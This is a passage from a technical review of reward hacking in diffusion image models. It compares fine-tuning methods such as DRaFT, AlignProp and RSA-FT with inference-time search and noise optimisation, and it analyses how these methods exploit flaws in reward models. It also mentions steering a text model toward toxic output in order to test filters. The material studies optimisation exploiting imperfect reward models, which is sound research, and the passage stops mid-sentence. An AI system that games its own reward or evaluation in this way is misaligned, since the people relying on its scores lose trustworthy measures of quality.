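### Why a shorter path works better

Full backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the reward, and truncation gives a biased one. Even so, when Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, the truncated versions did better for the same number of training steps:

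| Steps the gradient passes through | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 after training (base model: 0.2695) | 0.3467 | 0.3500 | 0.3431 | 0.3116 | 0.3033 |

The likely reason is that the gradient terms for early steps contain long products of the matrices J_s. If, for illustration, each J_s stretched the gradient by 10%, the term for the tenth-last step would grow by a factor of 2.4 and the term for the first step by a factor of 107. Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew sharply with K. Beyond K = 30, the gradient they measured was almost at right angles to the DRaFT-1 gradient, so the long products had come to dominate the update.

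Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length. Very tight clipping substantially improved training through all 50 steps but did not fully close the gap with DRaFT-1, which trained almost equally well at every clipping level from 0.001 to 1,000. Clipping may have fallen short because it changes only the length of an update, not its direction.

Full backpropagation failed more dramatically for Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They attribute this to over-optimisation of the reward and present random truncation as the cure. Unstable training fits Clark and colleagues' results better. Backpropagation through all 50 steps gave the lowest HPSv2 score in their comparison, and over-optimisation should have given a high one. Truncation is a doubtful remedy for reward hacking in any case, because it lets the optimiser reach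 higher scores, and DRaFT's truncated versions still collapsed to near-identical pictures when training continued.

Studies disagree on the best K. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Prabhudesai and colleagues reported average HPSv2 rewards of 2.91 for K = 1, 3.14 for K = 10 and 3.30 for random K (their scale is about ten times Clark and colleagues'). Clark and colleagues found K = 1 slightly better than K = 10. Xu and colleagues say that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, yet DRaFT-1, which also trains on only the last step, slightly outscored ReFL in Clark and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ in several ways that could matter. For instance, Xu and colleagues trained in half precision, whereas Clark and colleagues kept their LoRA matrices in full precision.

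### Why training the last step changes the whole image

DRaFT-1 computes its gradient only at the last sampling step, but the resulting update also changes the network's predictions at earlier steps, including the first ones, which set the layout. This happens because the model uses the same weights at all 50 steps, with the step number as an input.

Clark and colleagues tested the effect of using the LoRA matrices for only part of the sampling. When they switched the matrices on near the end, the images changed substantially only if the matrices were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. When they used the matrices at the start and then switched them off, they found that the early steps mattered too. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a similar test on AlignProp, disabling the matrices for ten steps at a time, and found that early steps mostly affected what the picture showed, while late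 steps affected fine detail.

Even when truncation limits the reward gradient to one nearly noise-free step, an exploit can change an image's subject, composition and style, not only its surface texture.

### What DRaFT's models learned to draw

The clearest fault was that fine-tuning on the LAION aesthetic predictor made the pictures nearly identical. AlignProp raised the predictor's score to 8.94 on its training animals and 8.71 on unseen ones, compared with 7.18 and 6.82 for DDPO. Zhang and colleagues found that AlignProp already gave every animal the same painted style at a score of about 7, so the extra points are unlikely to reflect better pictures.

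Clark and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for twice as long on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The resulting model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, compared with less than half the time for the base model. However, it sometimes filled its pictures with detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. PickScore and HPSv2 learned from human choices, and an average preference for detailed images can outweigh a request for a plain one.

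Clark and colleagues also wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and rewarded images that survived compression with little error. When they reversed the sign to reward images that JPEG reproduces badly, the model produced dense high-frequency texture. When training went too far, the pictures lost much of their meaning, and one octopus had more than eight arms. Black and colleagues had used DDPO to reward large files, and their model filled its images with noise. Models trained with the two methods therefore exploited closely related rewards in much the same way.

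In the classifier experiment, Clark and colleagues deliberately looked for a weakness. They prompted the model for a bear, a dog and a mouse, and rewarded it when ResNet-50, an image classifier, labelled the result a cat. The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures. Earlier research had found that classifiers of this kind rely more on texture than on shape, and the fine-tuned generator exposed the same bias.

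Training on plain CLIP similarity raised the CLIP score, but image quality declined after many steps.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways to prevent collapse on the aesthetic predictor. One was to apply dropout, which randomly disables units in a network, to the reward model. The images still collapsed when dropout disabled 95% of the units. This may be because each update follows a different noisy version of the reward, but on average the updates still push the images toward the same kind of picture.

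Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding variety. They paired up the images in each training batch and added a bonus for the distance between the two images in each pair, measured either by pixel values or by LPIPS. Neither measure worked satisfactorily. A large LPIPS bonus increased variety within the batch, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylised. LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, so the bonus gave the optimiser a second imperfect score to exploit. Clark and colleagues had more success with LoRA scaling, which they preferred to a KL penalty and to early stopping.

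### How much of the gain carries over

Clark and colleagues tested whether gains are specific to one reward model by training on one and evaluating with another. Training with DRaFT-LV to maximise HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.3536. Training to maximise PickScore raised it only to 0.2870, about a fifth of that gain. Changing the training prompts had a much smaller effect. A model trained to maximise HPSv2 on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, still reached 0.3349 on the HPSv2 benchmark.

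PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on different people's choices, so part of the four-fifths of the gain that did not transfer reflects differences in taste rather than hacking. Training a model on PickScore does not teach it preferences that only HPSv2's annotators had. Some of the fifth that did transfer may still be hacking, because both reward models are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP network and may share errors.

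The size of the HPSv2 gain is also suspicious when compared with the differences between generators that had no reward fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues list benchmark scores for eight of these, from GLIDE at 0.2355 to Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 at 0.2786. The much larger SDXL scores 0.2773. Fine-tuning raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score by 0.084, nearly twice the gap between the worst and best of the eight. HPSv2 was trained on images from a wide range of generators, but probably few that scored near 0.35, so its scores in that range are largely extrapolation.

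Human comparisons show that part of the gain is real. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare images from an HPSv2-trained AlignProp model and the base model. The workers preferred AlignProp's image quality in 79.2% of 500 responses and its match to the prompt in 65.6%. In Xu and colleagues' evaluation on 466 real user prompts, ReFL's images beat the base model's 58.8% of the time. Like other win rates, these figures may not reflect a loss of variety.

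Xu and colleagues also evaluated RAFT, a method that doesn't use reward gradients. It generates images, fine-tunes the model on the ones that the reward model ranks highest, and repeats. RAFT's win rate against the base model fell from 49.9% after one round to 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. This suggests that fine-tuning can damage a model quickly even without a reward gradient, though an independent test would be stronger evidence, since Xu and colleagues were comparing RAFT with their own method.

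### Steep rewards and easy exploits

Gradients nevertheless make it much easier to find weaknesses. A 512 by 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. Among all tiny changes of a given size, the one along the gradient raises the reward most. A random change of the same size typically moves the reward only about 1/890 as much (1/√786,432). DDPO is more efficient than this figure suggests, because the network turns its noise into plausible variations of the image and DDPO averages over many samples. But DDPO can reinforce a flaw only after it has appeared in a sample, whereas a gradient can point toward a pattern that no sample has yet contained.

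A fine-tuned model must use the same weights for every prompt and starting noise, so training favours changes that raise the reward on many images at once. That may be why the exploits are so often a style, texture or colour scheme shared across images.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* compares reward hacking with adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for people to notice reverses a classifier's answer. It proposes that hacking occurs where the reward is sharp, meaning that small changes to an image alter the score a great deal. It measures sharpness as

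S = E_x[ r(x) − min_{‖ε‖<ρ} r(x + ε) ],

the average drop in reward when each image moves to the worst-scoring point within a small distance ρ. For small ρ, this is roughly ρ times the length of the reward's gradient.

To test the idea, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness throughout. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. These scores were used as substitutes for human preference, and no people rated the images for this measurement. A linear relation with sharpness accounts for about 64% of the variation in PickScore and 45% in ImageReward.

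Held-out scores tended to be lower when HPSv2 was steeper, which suggests that steepness could serve as a warning sign during training. These correlations don't establish that steepness causes hacking, because two measurements can move together simply because both change over time. For example, as the generator moves away from the images that HPSv2 learned from, the score could become both steeper and less reliable. Reducing the steepness would then leave the cause of the hacking in place. Successive checkpoints also resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate runs.

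An intervention is a better test of cause. RSA-FT, the method that the same paper proposes, trains on a flattened reward:

r̃(x, c) = min_{‖x′ − x‖<ρ} r(x′, c).

RSA-FT aims to score each image by the lowest reward in its neighbourhood. An image on a narrow peak then loses most of its advantage, while an image on a broad plateau keeps it. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so RSA-FT takes one small step from the finished image in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, then computes the training gradient there. To a first approximation, this maximises r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, the original reward minus a penalty for steepness. RSA-FT also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before it computes each update. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model.

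The researchers added RSA-FT to several existing methods, all trained on HPSv2. One of them, DRTune, sends the gradient through only a tenth of the sampling steps, spaced evenly. Like ReFL, it scores a one-step guess. In the table, each arrow runs from the method alone to the method with RSA-FT.

| Base model | Method | HPSv2.1 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | no fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
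| SD 1.5 | DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| SD 1.5 | AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| SDXL | no fine-tuning | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
| SDXL | DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| SD 3 | no fine-tuning | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| SD 3 | DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |
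| FLUX.1-dev | no fine-tuning | 29.76 | 22.51 | 0.906 |
| FLUX.1-dev | DRTune | 29.99 → 30.25 | 22.59 → 22.67 | 0.926 → 0.961 |

RSA-FT raised both held-out scores in every row. Its effect on AlignProp looks most like a cure for hacking, because training raised HPSv2 but lowered PickScore without RSA-FT, and raised both with it. But AlignProp is also the least convincing baseline. It scored 24.93 on HPSv2, far below ReFL's 34.95 in the same experiments, although Prabhudesai and colleagues had found AlignProp the better of the two. Some of AlignProp's seven-point gain may come from fixing a run that was training badly.

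RSA-FT raised the target score as well as the held-out scores. A method that trained better would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit comes from avoiding sharp regions. RSA-FT also doesn't always keep the model closer to its starting point. Drift, measured by FID against the base model's images, fell from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but rose slightly for DRTune, from 88.8 to 92.9.

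The two perturbations also don't help consistently when used alone. With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding either one lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, while adding both gave 21.92.

The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, where there was less room for improvement. DRTune alone lowered PickScore by only 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 3 and raised both held-out scores on FLUX. Training on these newer models was also much shorter, at 2,000 updates of four images each, compared with 2,500 updates of 32 images on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it may have stopped before serious hacking could develop. The researchers also ran a human study with 17 annotators, but they consider it too small for firm conclusions.

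Flattening the reward can help only with narrow errors. If a reward model overrates all artwork, or all saturated colours, an image's near neighbours also score too high, so the minimum over a small neighbourhood is still too high. Neither the flattened reward nor the held-out scores penalise repetition, so a model could achieve the gains in the table and still show the kind of collapse that Clark and colleagues observed.

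## How can selecting among samples exploit a reward when the weights stay fixed?

Selection-based search only chooses among images that the frozen model generates, so it can't teach the model to produce anything new. But if the model already generates some bad images that score well, search can find them, and it finds them more often as it compares more candidates. How rare a flaw it can find depends on whether the candidates are sampled independently from the base model or build on candidates selected earlier.

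### Four search procedures

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three procedures. The simplest is best-of-n, which the paper calls random search. It draws n starting noises independently at random.

Zero-order search starts from one noise, called the pivot. It draws N noises at a fixed distance from the pivot, makes an image from each, and moves the pivot to the noise whose image scored highest. Then it repeats this around the new pivot. "Zero-order" means the search uses only reward values, not derivatives.

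Search over paths selects among partly denoised images. It denoises N samples of starting noise part of the way, then makes M copies of each result and adds different fresh noise to each copy. It denoises the copies until they are slightly less noisy than before the fresh noise was added. It then predicts each finished image in one step, scores the predictions, keeps the N best candidates, and repeats until the images are clean.

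*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Feynman–Kac steering, which denoises k images, called particles, in parallel. At chosen steps, it scores a one-step guess of each particle's final image and converts the score into a weight, called a potential. It then draws k particles from the current k, with replacement and in proportion to their potentials, so high scorers are duplicated and low scorers tend to disappear. Copies of the same particle drift apart because later steps add fresh noise. The potentials along each path multiply to exp(λ·r(x_0, c)), so with enough particles the outputs approach the reward-tilted target, where λ = 1/β. DAS belongs to the same family of methods.

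### How far best-of-n can move from the base model

For a given prompt, let F(s) be the probability that an image from the base model scores at most s, and suppose that ties never happen. Image x wins if one of the n candidates is x and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n candidates could be x, which contributes a factor of n·p_base(x), and the others all score lower with probability F(r(x))^(n−1). The density of the chosen image is therefore

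p_n(x) = n · F(r(x))^(n−1) · p_base(x).

This formula uses the reward only to rank images. An exploit that scores far above every other image therefore gains no more than if it had barely ranked first. With n = 16, the highest-scoring images become 16 times as likely as before, images at about the 83rd percentile stay as likely as they were, and an image with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

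Since F is never more than 1,

p_n(x) ≤ n · p_base(x).

The same limit applies to any group of images. If a fault appears in one of every million base images, it can appear in at most 16 of every million images selected at n = 16, whatever the reward model's errors. For the same reason, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model can't exceed log n.

The bound effectively rules out images that the base model almost never makes. When Black and colleagues rewarded large files, DDPO eventually produced pure noise, because each training round started from the model the previous round had shifted. Best-of-n starts from the same base model each time, so small shifts can't add up. It can't collapse to a single picture either. If all of its outputs fall within some set of images, the base model must give that set a probability of at least 1/n. Best-of-16 can therefore discard at most fifteen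 sixteenths of the model's variety.

Common faults are another matter. If a faulty image always outscores a sound one, best-of-n returns a fault whenever at least one candidate has it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n for a fault with base rate q:

| Share of base images with the fault | Share after best-of-16 | Share after best-of-96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0096% |
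| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 62% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | over 99.9% |

Faults with base rates of 1% or 10% are easy to find in text-to-image models. The model may give some images a style that the reward model overrates, or leave out part of the prompt. The rates depend on the prompt. Black and colleagues' base model never drew "a dolphin riding a bike", so for that prompt best-of-n would probably have chosen the best-looking of the incorrect images.

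Not every error in the reward model makes the chosen images worse. Suppose that each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with equal spread. Only half of the score gained by selection is then real, but quality still keeps rising with n. For quality to fall, the reward model must make rare, large errors that dominate the top of the ranking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports such a fall in language models, where the performance of standard best-of-n first rises and then drops as n grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in robot control, where the top scorer is increasingly an overestimated candidate. Choosing at random among the high scorers, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly there.

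### Why local search and resampling can reach rarer faults

The bound assumes that all n candidates are independent draws from the base model. Zero-order search, path search and Feynman–Kac steering violate this assumption because they generate later candidates from those selected earlier.

Suppose that an exploit needs three features, which emerge at different stages of denoising. Each appears independently 1% of the time and raises the score by itself. All three appear together in one in a million images from the base model, so best-of-300 finds the exploit at most 3 times in 10,000. A search could instead split the same 300 candidates into three rounds of 100, with each round building on the best candidate from the previous one. Each round has a 63% chance of producing its feature, so the search ends with the full exploit about 25% of the time.

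Resampling works the same way. With k particles, one round can spread a feature from a single particle to all k. After R rounds and a final choice, a feature can appear at up to k^(R+1) times its base rate, compared with up to k times for best-of-k.

Singhal and colleagues rewarded a text diffusion model's outputs for toxicity, which could be useful for testing safety filters. With eight particles, Feynman–Kac steering raised the share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%. Best-of-8 sampling could have reached at most 2.4% from the same base rate, and would have needed a base rate of about 12% to match the result. Toxicity was the goal here, but the same process could amplify a rare fault that a reward model happened to score highly.

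A stronger search can also find images that really are better. Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward to steer Stable Diffusion 2.1. With three particles, the steered model beat a fine-tuned version of the larger SDXL on GenEval, a test of prompt fidelity. GenEval wasn't the reward, so the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting ImageReward.

### What each reward model selects

Ma and colleagues first tested search on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, with the image generator SiT-XL. As reward models they used classifiers built on CLIP and on DINO, another image network, and selected the images that most clearly belonged to the requested class. More search improved the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently. But the images became less varied, and with enough computation they collapsed toward a few types. Ma and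 colleagues named this "verifier hacking", since they call reward models "verifiers". The loss of variety is compatible with the bound on best-of-n, because a large n allows the search to discard most of the model's variety. Zero-order search and path search lost less variety, which Ma and colleagues attribute to these methods staying near their starting noises.

For text-to-image generation they used FLUX.1-dev with 200 prompts from the benchmark DrawBench and one image per prompt. An ordinary image took 30 network evaluations, and each search could spend 2,880 more, enough for 96 candidates under best-of-n. The reward models were the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward. A fourth option, the ensemble, ranked the candidates separately on each of the three and chose the one with the best average rank. As an outside check, Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the images from 0 to 100 on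 prompt accuracy, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. The table gives the results for best-of-n:

| Reward used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
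| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for either beauty or prompt match lowered the other by only 2 or 3%, and Gemini's grade rose in every case. Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to biases in the rewards. The aesthetic predictor often gives high scores to highly stylised images that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore rewards a close match at the expense of visual quality. By comparison, DRaFT's models collapsed to near-identical pictures when fine-tuned on the aesthetic predictor. Ma and colleagues argue that search avoids such a collapse because it leaves the model intact and its samples stay within the learned distribution, and the bound supports this argument for best-of-96.

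ImageReward was the safest single choice, since selecting for it raised all the other scores. The ensemble achieved about half of the possible gain in aesthetic score and CLIPScore and 72% of the possible gain in ImageReward, and it had the highest Gemini grade. Averaging ranks helps because when only one reward model overrates an image, the error affects only one of the image's three ranks. It protects less against errors the models share, and both the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore depend on CLIP. Gemini's grade is the only held-out score for the ensemble, because the others were all used to select the images.

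For every reward, zero-order search and path search raised the target score less than best-of-n did with the same budget. Staying near the starting noise didn't clearly protect the held-out scores. When the target was the aesthetic score, ImageReward was 0.96 and 0.95 with the two local methods, slightly below the 0.97 of unselected images, while best-of-n reached 0.99. These differences are too small, on 200 images, to establish which method is safer.

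Ma and colleagues also tested prompt fidelity on T2I-CompBench, using 1,800 prompts, two images per prompt and enough computation for 64 candidates. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Reward used for selection | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Number of objects | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
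| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

Selecting with the aesthetic predictor hurt texture most, lowering its score by 7%. This can happen within the bound because FLUX.1-dev already gives some objects the wrong texture, and a predictor that ignores the prompt can't reject those images. The aesthetic predictor probably also lowered the ensemble's scores, which were worse than those of ImageReward alone in all six categories. ImageReward's lead may come partly from the evaluation, because the benchmark judges colour, shape and texture with a BLIP model and ImageReward is built on BLIP. But ImageReward also led on spatial relations, which a separate object detector measures.

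Ma and colleagues also combined search with fine-tuning. They started from a version of SDXL fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO, which trains on people's choices between pairs of images, and replaced ImageReward with PickScore in the ensemble. Fine-tuning had raised PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and search raised it to 23.54. The aesthetic score and CLIPScore also rose slightly, but the ensemble included all three scores, so none is a held-out check. The bound then applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original. If fine-tuning has made a fault a thousand times more common, best-of-n can multiply that new rate by up to n.

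### Larger and more directed searches

Ma and colleagues' zero-order search adjusts only the starting noise. In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, Ramesh and Mardani (2025) also search over the fresh noise at every denoising step. At each step, their ε-greedy method starts from a random noise sample, called the pivot, and runs 20 rounds of four candidates. Each candidate has a 40% chance of being a new random draw and otherwise lies near the pivot. The method predicts the finished image from each candidate in one step and scores the prediction. The candidate with the highest score becomes the next pivot. Generating an image this way therefore takes about 80 times as many network evaluations as ordinary sampling.

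They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with deliberately awkward combinations of prompt and reward, such as rewarding brightness for "a black lizard". The search raised average brightness from 0.48 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is pure white, while best-of-4 reached 0.52 with a twentieth of the computation. When the reward was a small file, the search blurred the picture or turned a photograph into something like a cartoon. Under both rewards, it sometimes hid or shrank the subject. Fine-tuning with DDPO had also removed backgrounds and smoothed pictures when Black and colleagues rewarded small files, so the search produced some of the same faults without changing the weights. Rewarding CLIP similarity had a better effect, bringing out distinctive features such as the curved beak of a kākāpō.

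With larger steps around the pivot, the search sometimes produced completely white images for brightness and single-colour images for compressibility. Ramesh and Mardani explain that the search had found noises far outside the model's Gaussian noise distribution. A Gaussian array of d numbers nearly always has a length close to √d. Each search step moves the array by up to λ√(2d), and random steps in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. Twenty full steps would make the array about 38% too long at the usual λ of 0.15, and more than six times its normal length at λ = 1. The search often resets this growth by drawing fresh random noise, which may explain why blank images appeared only at large λ.

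Elsewhere in the paper, Ramesh and Mardani say their methods avoid mode collapse and ensure "distributional guarantees" because they search only at inference time. The blank images are evidence against such a general claim. Frozen weights keep outputs near the base distribution only if the noise stays close to what the sampler would normally draw.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gradually changes the distribution from which it draws starting noise, rather than moving one pivot. It splits the noise into coarse and fine patterns and freezes the fine ones. It then draws coarse patterns from a Gaussian, scores the resulting images, and shifts the Gaussian's mean and spread toward the best candidates. Ye and colleagues argue that freezing the fine patterns blocks the imperceptible high-frequency changes that gradient-based search can exploit. But coarse patterns largely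 determine an image's structure, so searching over them could still exploit a reward that favors a certain layout or an empty background. Each round also moves the Gaussian further from the base model's noise, so the best-of-n bound doesn't apply to the total number of candidates.

Combining local and global search brings back the reward's gradient. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models Through Classical Search* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a global search to select among the kinds of image that the base model makes, then a gradient-guided local search to push candidates beyond them. The global search can therefore select exploits that the local search has created. To reduce this risk, they used a different reward model for each search. To generate specific classes with an unconditional ImageNet model, they guided the local search with one classifier, selected the results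 with another, and used a third to check whether the images showed the right class.

Adding a second classifier raised accuracy from 35.8% to 49.2% with best-of-8 as the global search, and from 46.5% to 55.9% with a particle search of the same size. The researchers' claim that two classifiers outperform one at half the computation holds for best-of-n but not for the particle search, which reached 44.3% with two classifiers and four particles and 46.5% with one classifier and eight. The two classifiers were versions of the same vision transformer that took images at different resolutions, so they probably shared some errors. More varied classifiers might have helped more.

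### Unreliable scores for unfinished images

Path search, Feynman–Kac steering and noise trajectory search all score one-step guesses of the final image during denoising. Early guesses are blurry because they average over many images that could still emerge, so ReFL scores guesses only late in denoising.

In *Verifier Matters*, Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2025) measured how well early scores predict final scores for two video generators, Latte and CogVideoX, using three reward models. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the score at each stage and the score of the finished video. A correlation of 1 would mean the early scores predicted the final ones perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

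| Generator and reward model | 5% denoised | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latte, VideoReward | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Latte, VisionReward | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Latte, VBench ensemble | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CogVideoX, VideoReward | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| CogVideoX, VisionReward | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
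| CogVideoX, VBench ensemble | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At 5%, selection is close to random, and at 10% it is still poor for Latte. Early mistakes matter because a search can't recover a candidate it has dropped. Baraldi and colleagues tested successive halving, which starts early in denoising and discards half of the remaining candidates at regular intervals. On Latte, it did worse than best-of-n at every budget they tried.

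A similar problem occurs in image generation. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used ImageReward to guide a four-particle search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, always copying the particle with the highest intermediate score gave a final reward of 0.667. Plain best-of-4, which ignores intermediate scores, gave 0.702. Spreading the copies over several particles raised the reward to 0.834, and giving early scores less weight raised it to 0.882. On FLUX.1-dev, their improved search reached 1.203 with four particles, versus 1.145 for Feynman–Kac steering, 1.113 for best-of-4 and 1.104 for path search. All of these runs targeted ImageReward, so the results measure how well each method raised that reward, and the high scores could still reflect reward hacking.

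Baraldi and colleagues tried to correct the early scores by fine-tuning VideoReward on 1,000 pairs of half-finished videos, with labels taken from the original model's scoring of the finished versions. At 15% of the way through Latte's denoising, the correlation between early and final scores rose from 0.09 to 0.50. In beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, the average VideoReward score on one prompt set rose from 0.15 to 1.18 with a budget of 1,200 network evaluations. Scores also rose in most other settings but fell in a few.

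VideoReward supplied the training labels, guided the search and scored the results, so we can't tell from these gains whether people would prefer the videos. The fine-tuned model also learned any errors in VideoReward's judgments of finished videos. If VideoReward overrates a certain kind of video, more accurate early predictions of its judgments could lead the search to such videos sooner.

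## Why does following the reward's gradient through the noise make search easier to fool?

Best-of-n can make a rare image at most n times more common, but noise optimisation has no such limit. It starts from one random noise sample and changes it by following the reward's gradient until the image scores well. The model's weights stay frozen, but the final image can come from noise that the sampler would almost never have drawn.

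### How noise optimisation works

With the weights and prompt fixed, the noise determines the image. Write z for all the noise that goes into one image and G(z) for the image that comes out. Noise optimisation looks for the z that maximises r(G(z)), starting from ordinary Gaussian noise. Each iteration generates the image, scores it, passes the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps to the noise, and moves the noise a little way uphill:

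z_new = z + ℓ · ∇_z r(G(z)),

where ℓ is the step size. DRaFT and AlignProp send a similar gradient into the weights, which have to work for every prompt. Noise optimisation finds a separate solution for each image, so it can use an exploit that works only once.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) gives DOODL (direct optimisation of diffusion latents) and DNO as the typical gradient-based methods. DOODL adjusts only the starting noise, x_T. It can begin with an existing image, run the sampler backwards to recover noise that would produce it, and adjust that noise to raise the image's CLIP or aesthetic score.

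*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) extended this to the fresh noise at every later step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the usual image size, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, while the paper's method, DNO, adjusts more than 800,000 over 50 sampling steps. Tang and colleagues found that adjusting the extra noise made optimisation much faster. The highest score DNO can reach is at least as high as with x_T alone, because noise-free sampling is equivalent to one particular choice of the fresh noise. But the extra freedom helps the optimiser find images that exploit the reward as well as better pictures.

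ReNO applies the idea to one-step generators such as SDXL-Turbo, which turn noise into an image in a single network pass. It can adjust only the starting noise, which it also regularises. Each iteration takes much less compute because the gradient passes through the network once instead of 50 or 100 times.

Tang and colleagues prove that if r(G(z)) is smooth, every sufficiently small step raises the average reward until the gradient vanishes. The theorem is about the reward model's score, so it applies equally to steps that exploit an error in that model and steps that improve the picture.

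### Why the limit on selection no longer applies

Suppose an exploit needs a certain pattern in the starting noise with a strength of at least 10, on a scale where random noise averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. About one random draw in 10^23 meets this condition, and best-of-96 can improve those odds only 96-fold. If the reward rises steadily with the pattern's strength, gradient ascent can add the pattern directly. This moves the noise a distance of 10, or about 8% of the array's usual length of 128. A real exploit is unlikely to depend on one pattern so neatly, but the example shows how a small, well-chosen change can produce an exploit that random search would almost never find.

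The frozen network offers less protection than one might expect. At a step that adds fresh noise z_t, the next array is μ_θ + σ_t z_t. An optimiser that controls z_t can reach any array x_{t−1} by setting

z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_θ) / σ_t.

At these steps the weights determine how unusual the noise must be to reach a given array, but they don't make any array unreachable.

Tang and colleagues showed this escape with a small diffusion model trained on points in a ring, 0.8 to 1.2 from the centre. They rewarded samples for being close to a point outside the ring, about 2 from the centre. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. Best-of-n would have returned the points on the ring nearest the target. Tang and colleagues also rewarded brightness on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck", and after 50 steps the duck was white.

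Following the gradient also produces high scores on learned rewards. When Kim and colleagues targeted HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO reached 0.375, compared with 0.306 for the particle method DAS and roughly 0.28 for the base model. DNO took nearly 20 minutes per image, about four times as long as DAS, so some of the difference may come from the longer running time.

### What typical noise does and does not guarantee

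One way to limit reward hacking is to keep the noise typical of what the sampler draws. High probability density doesn't show that noise is typical, because a Gaussian's density is highest when every number is zero, yet random draws of 16,384 numbers nearly always have a length close to 128. The network learned from such draws, so its predictions can go badly wrong when the noise is close to zero. Tang and colleagues identify unusual noise as a major cause of images that fall outside the base distribution.

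Keeping the length near 128 rules out near-zero noise and the oversized noise behind Ramesh and Mardani's blank images, but very different arrays can have the same length. In the example above, adding the pattern changes the length from 128 to about 128.4. Random draws vary in length with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a length check would miss the pattern even though it occurs by chance only once in 10^23 draws.

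DNO's optional regulariser checks more than length. It cuts the noise into m short pieces of k numbers each, usually pairs, then checks that the pieces average close to zero and that their covariance is close to the identity matrix. For the average, it uses the bound

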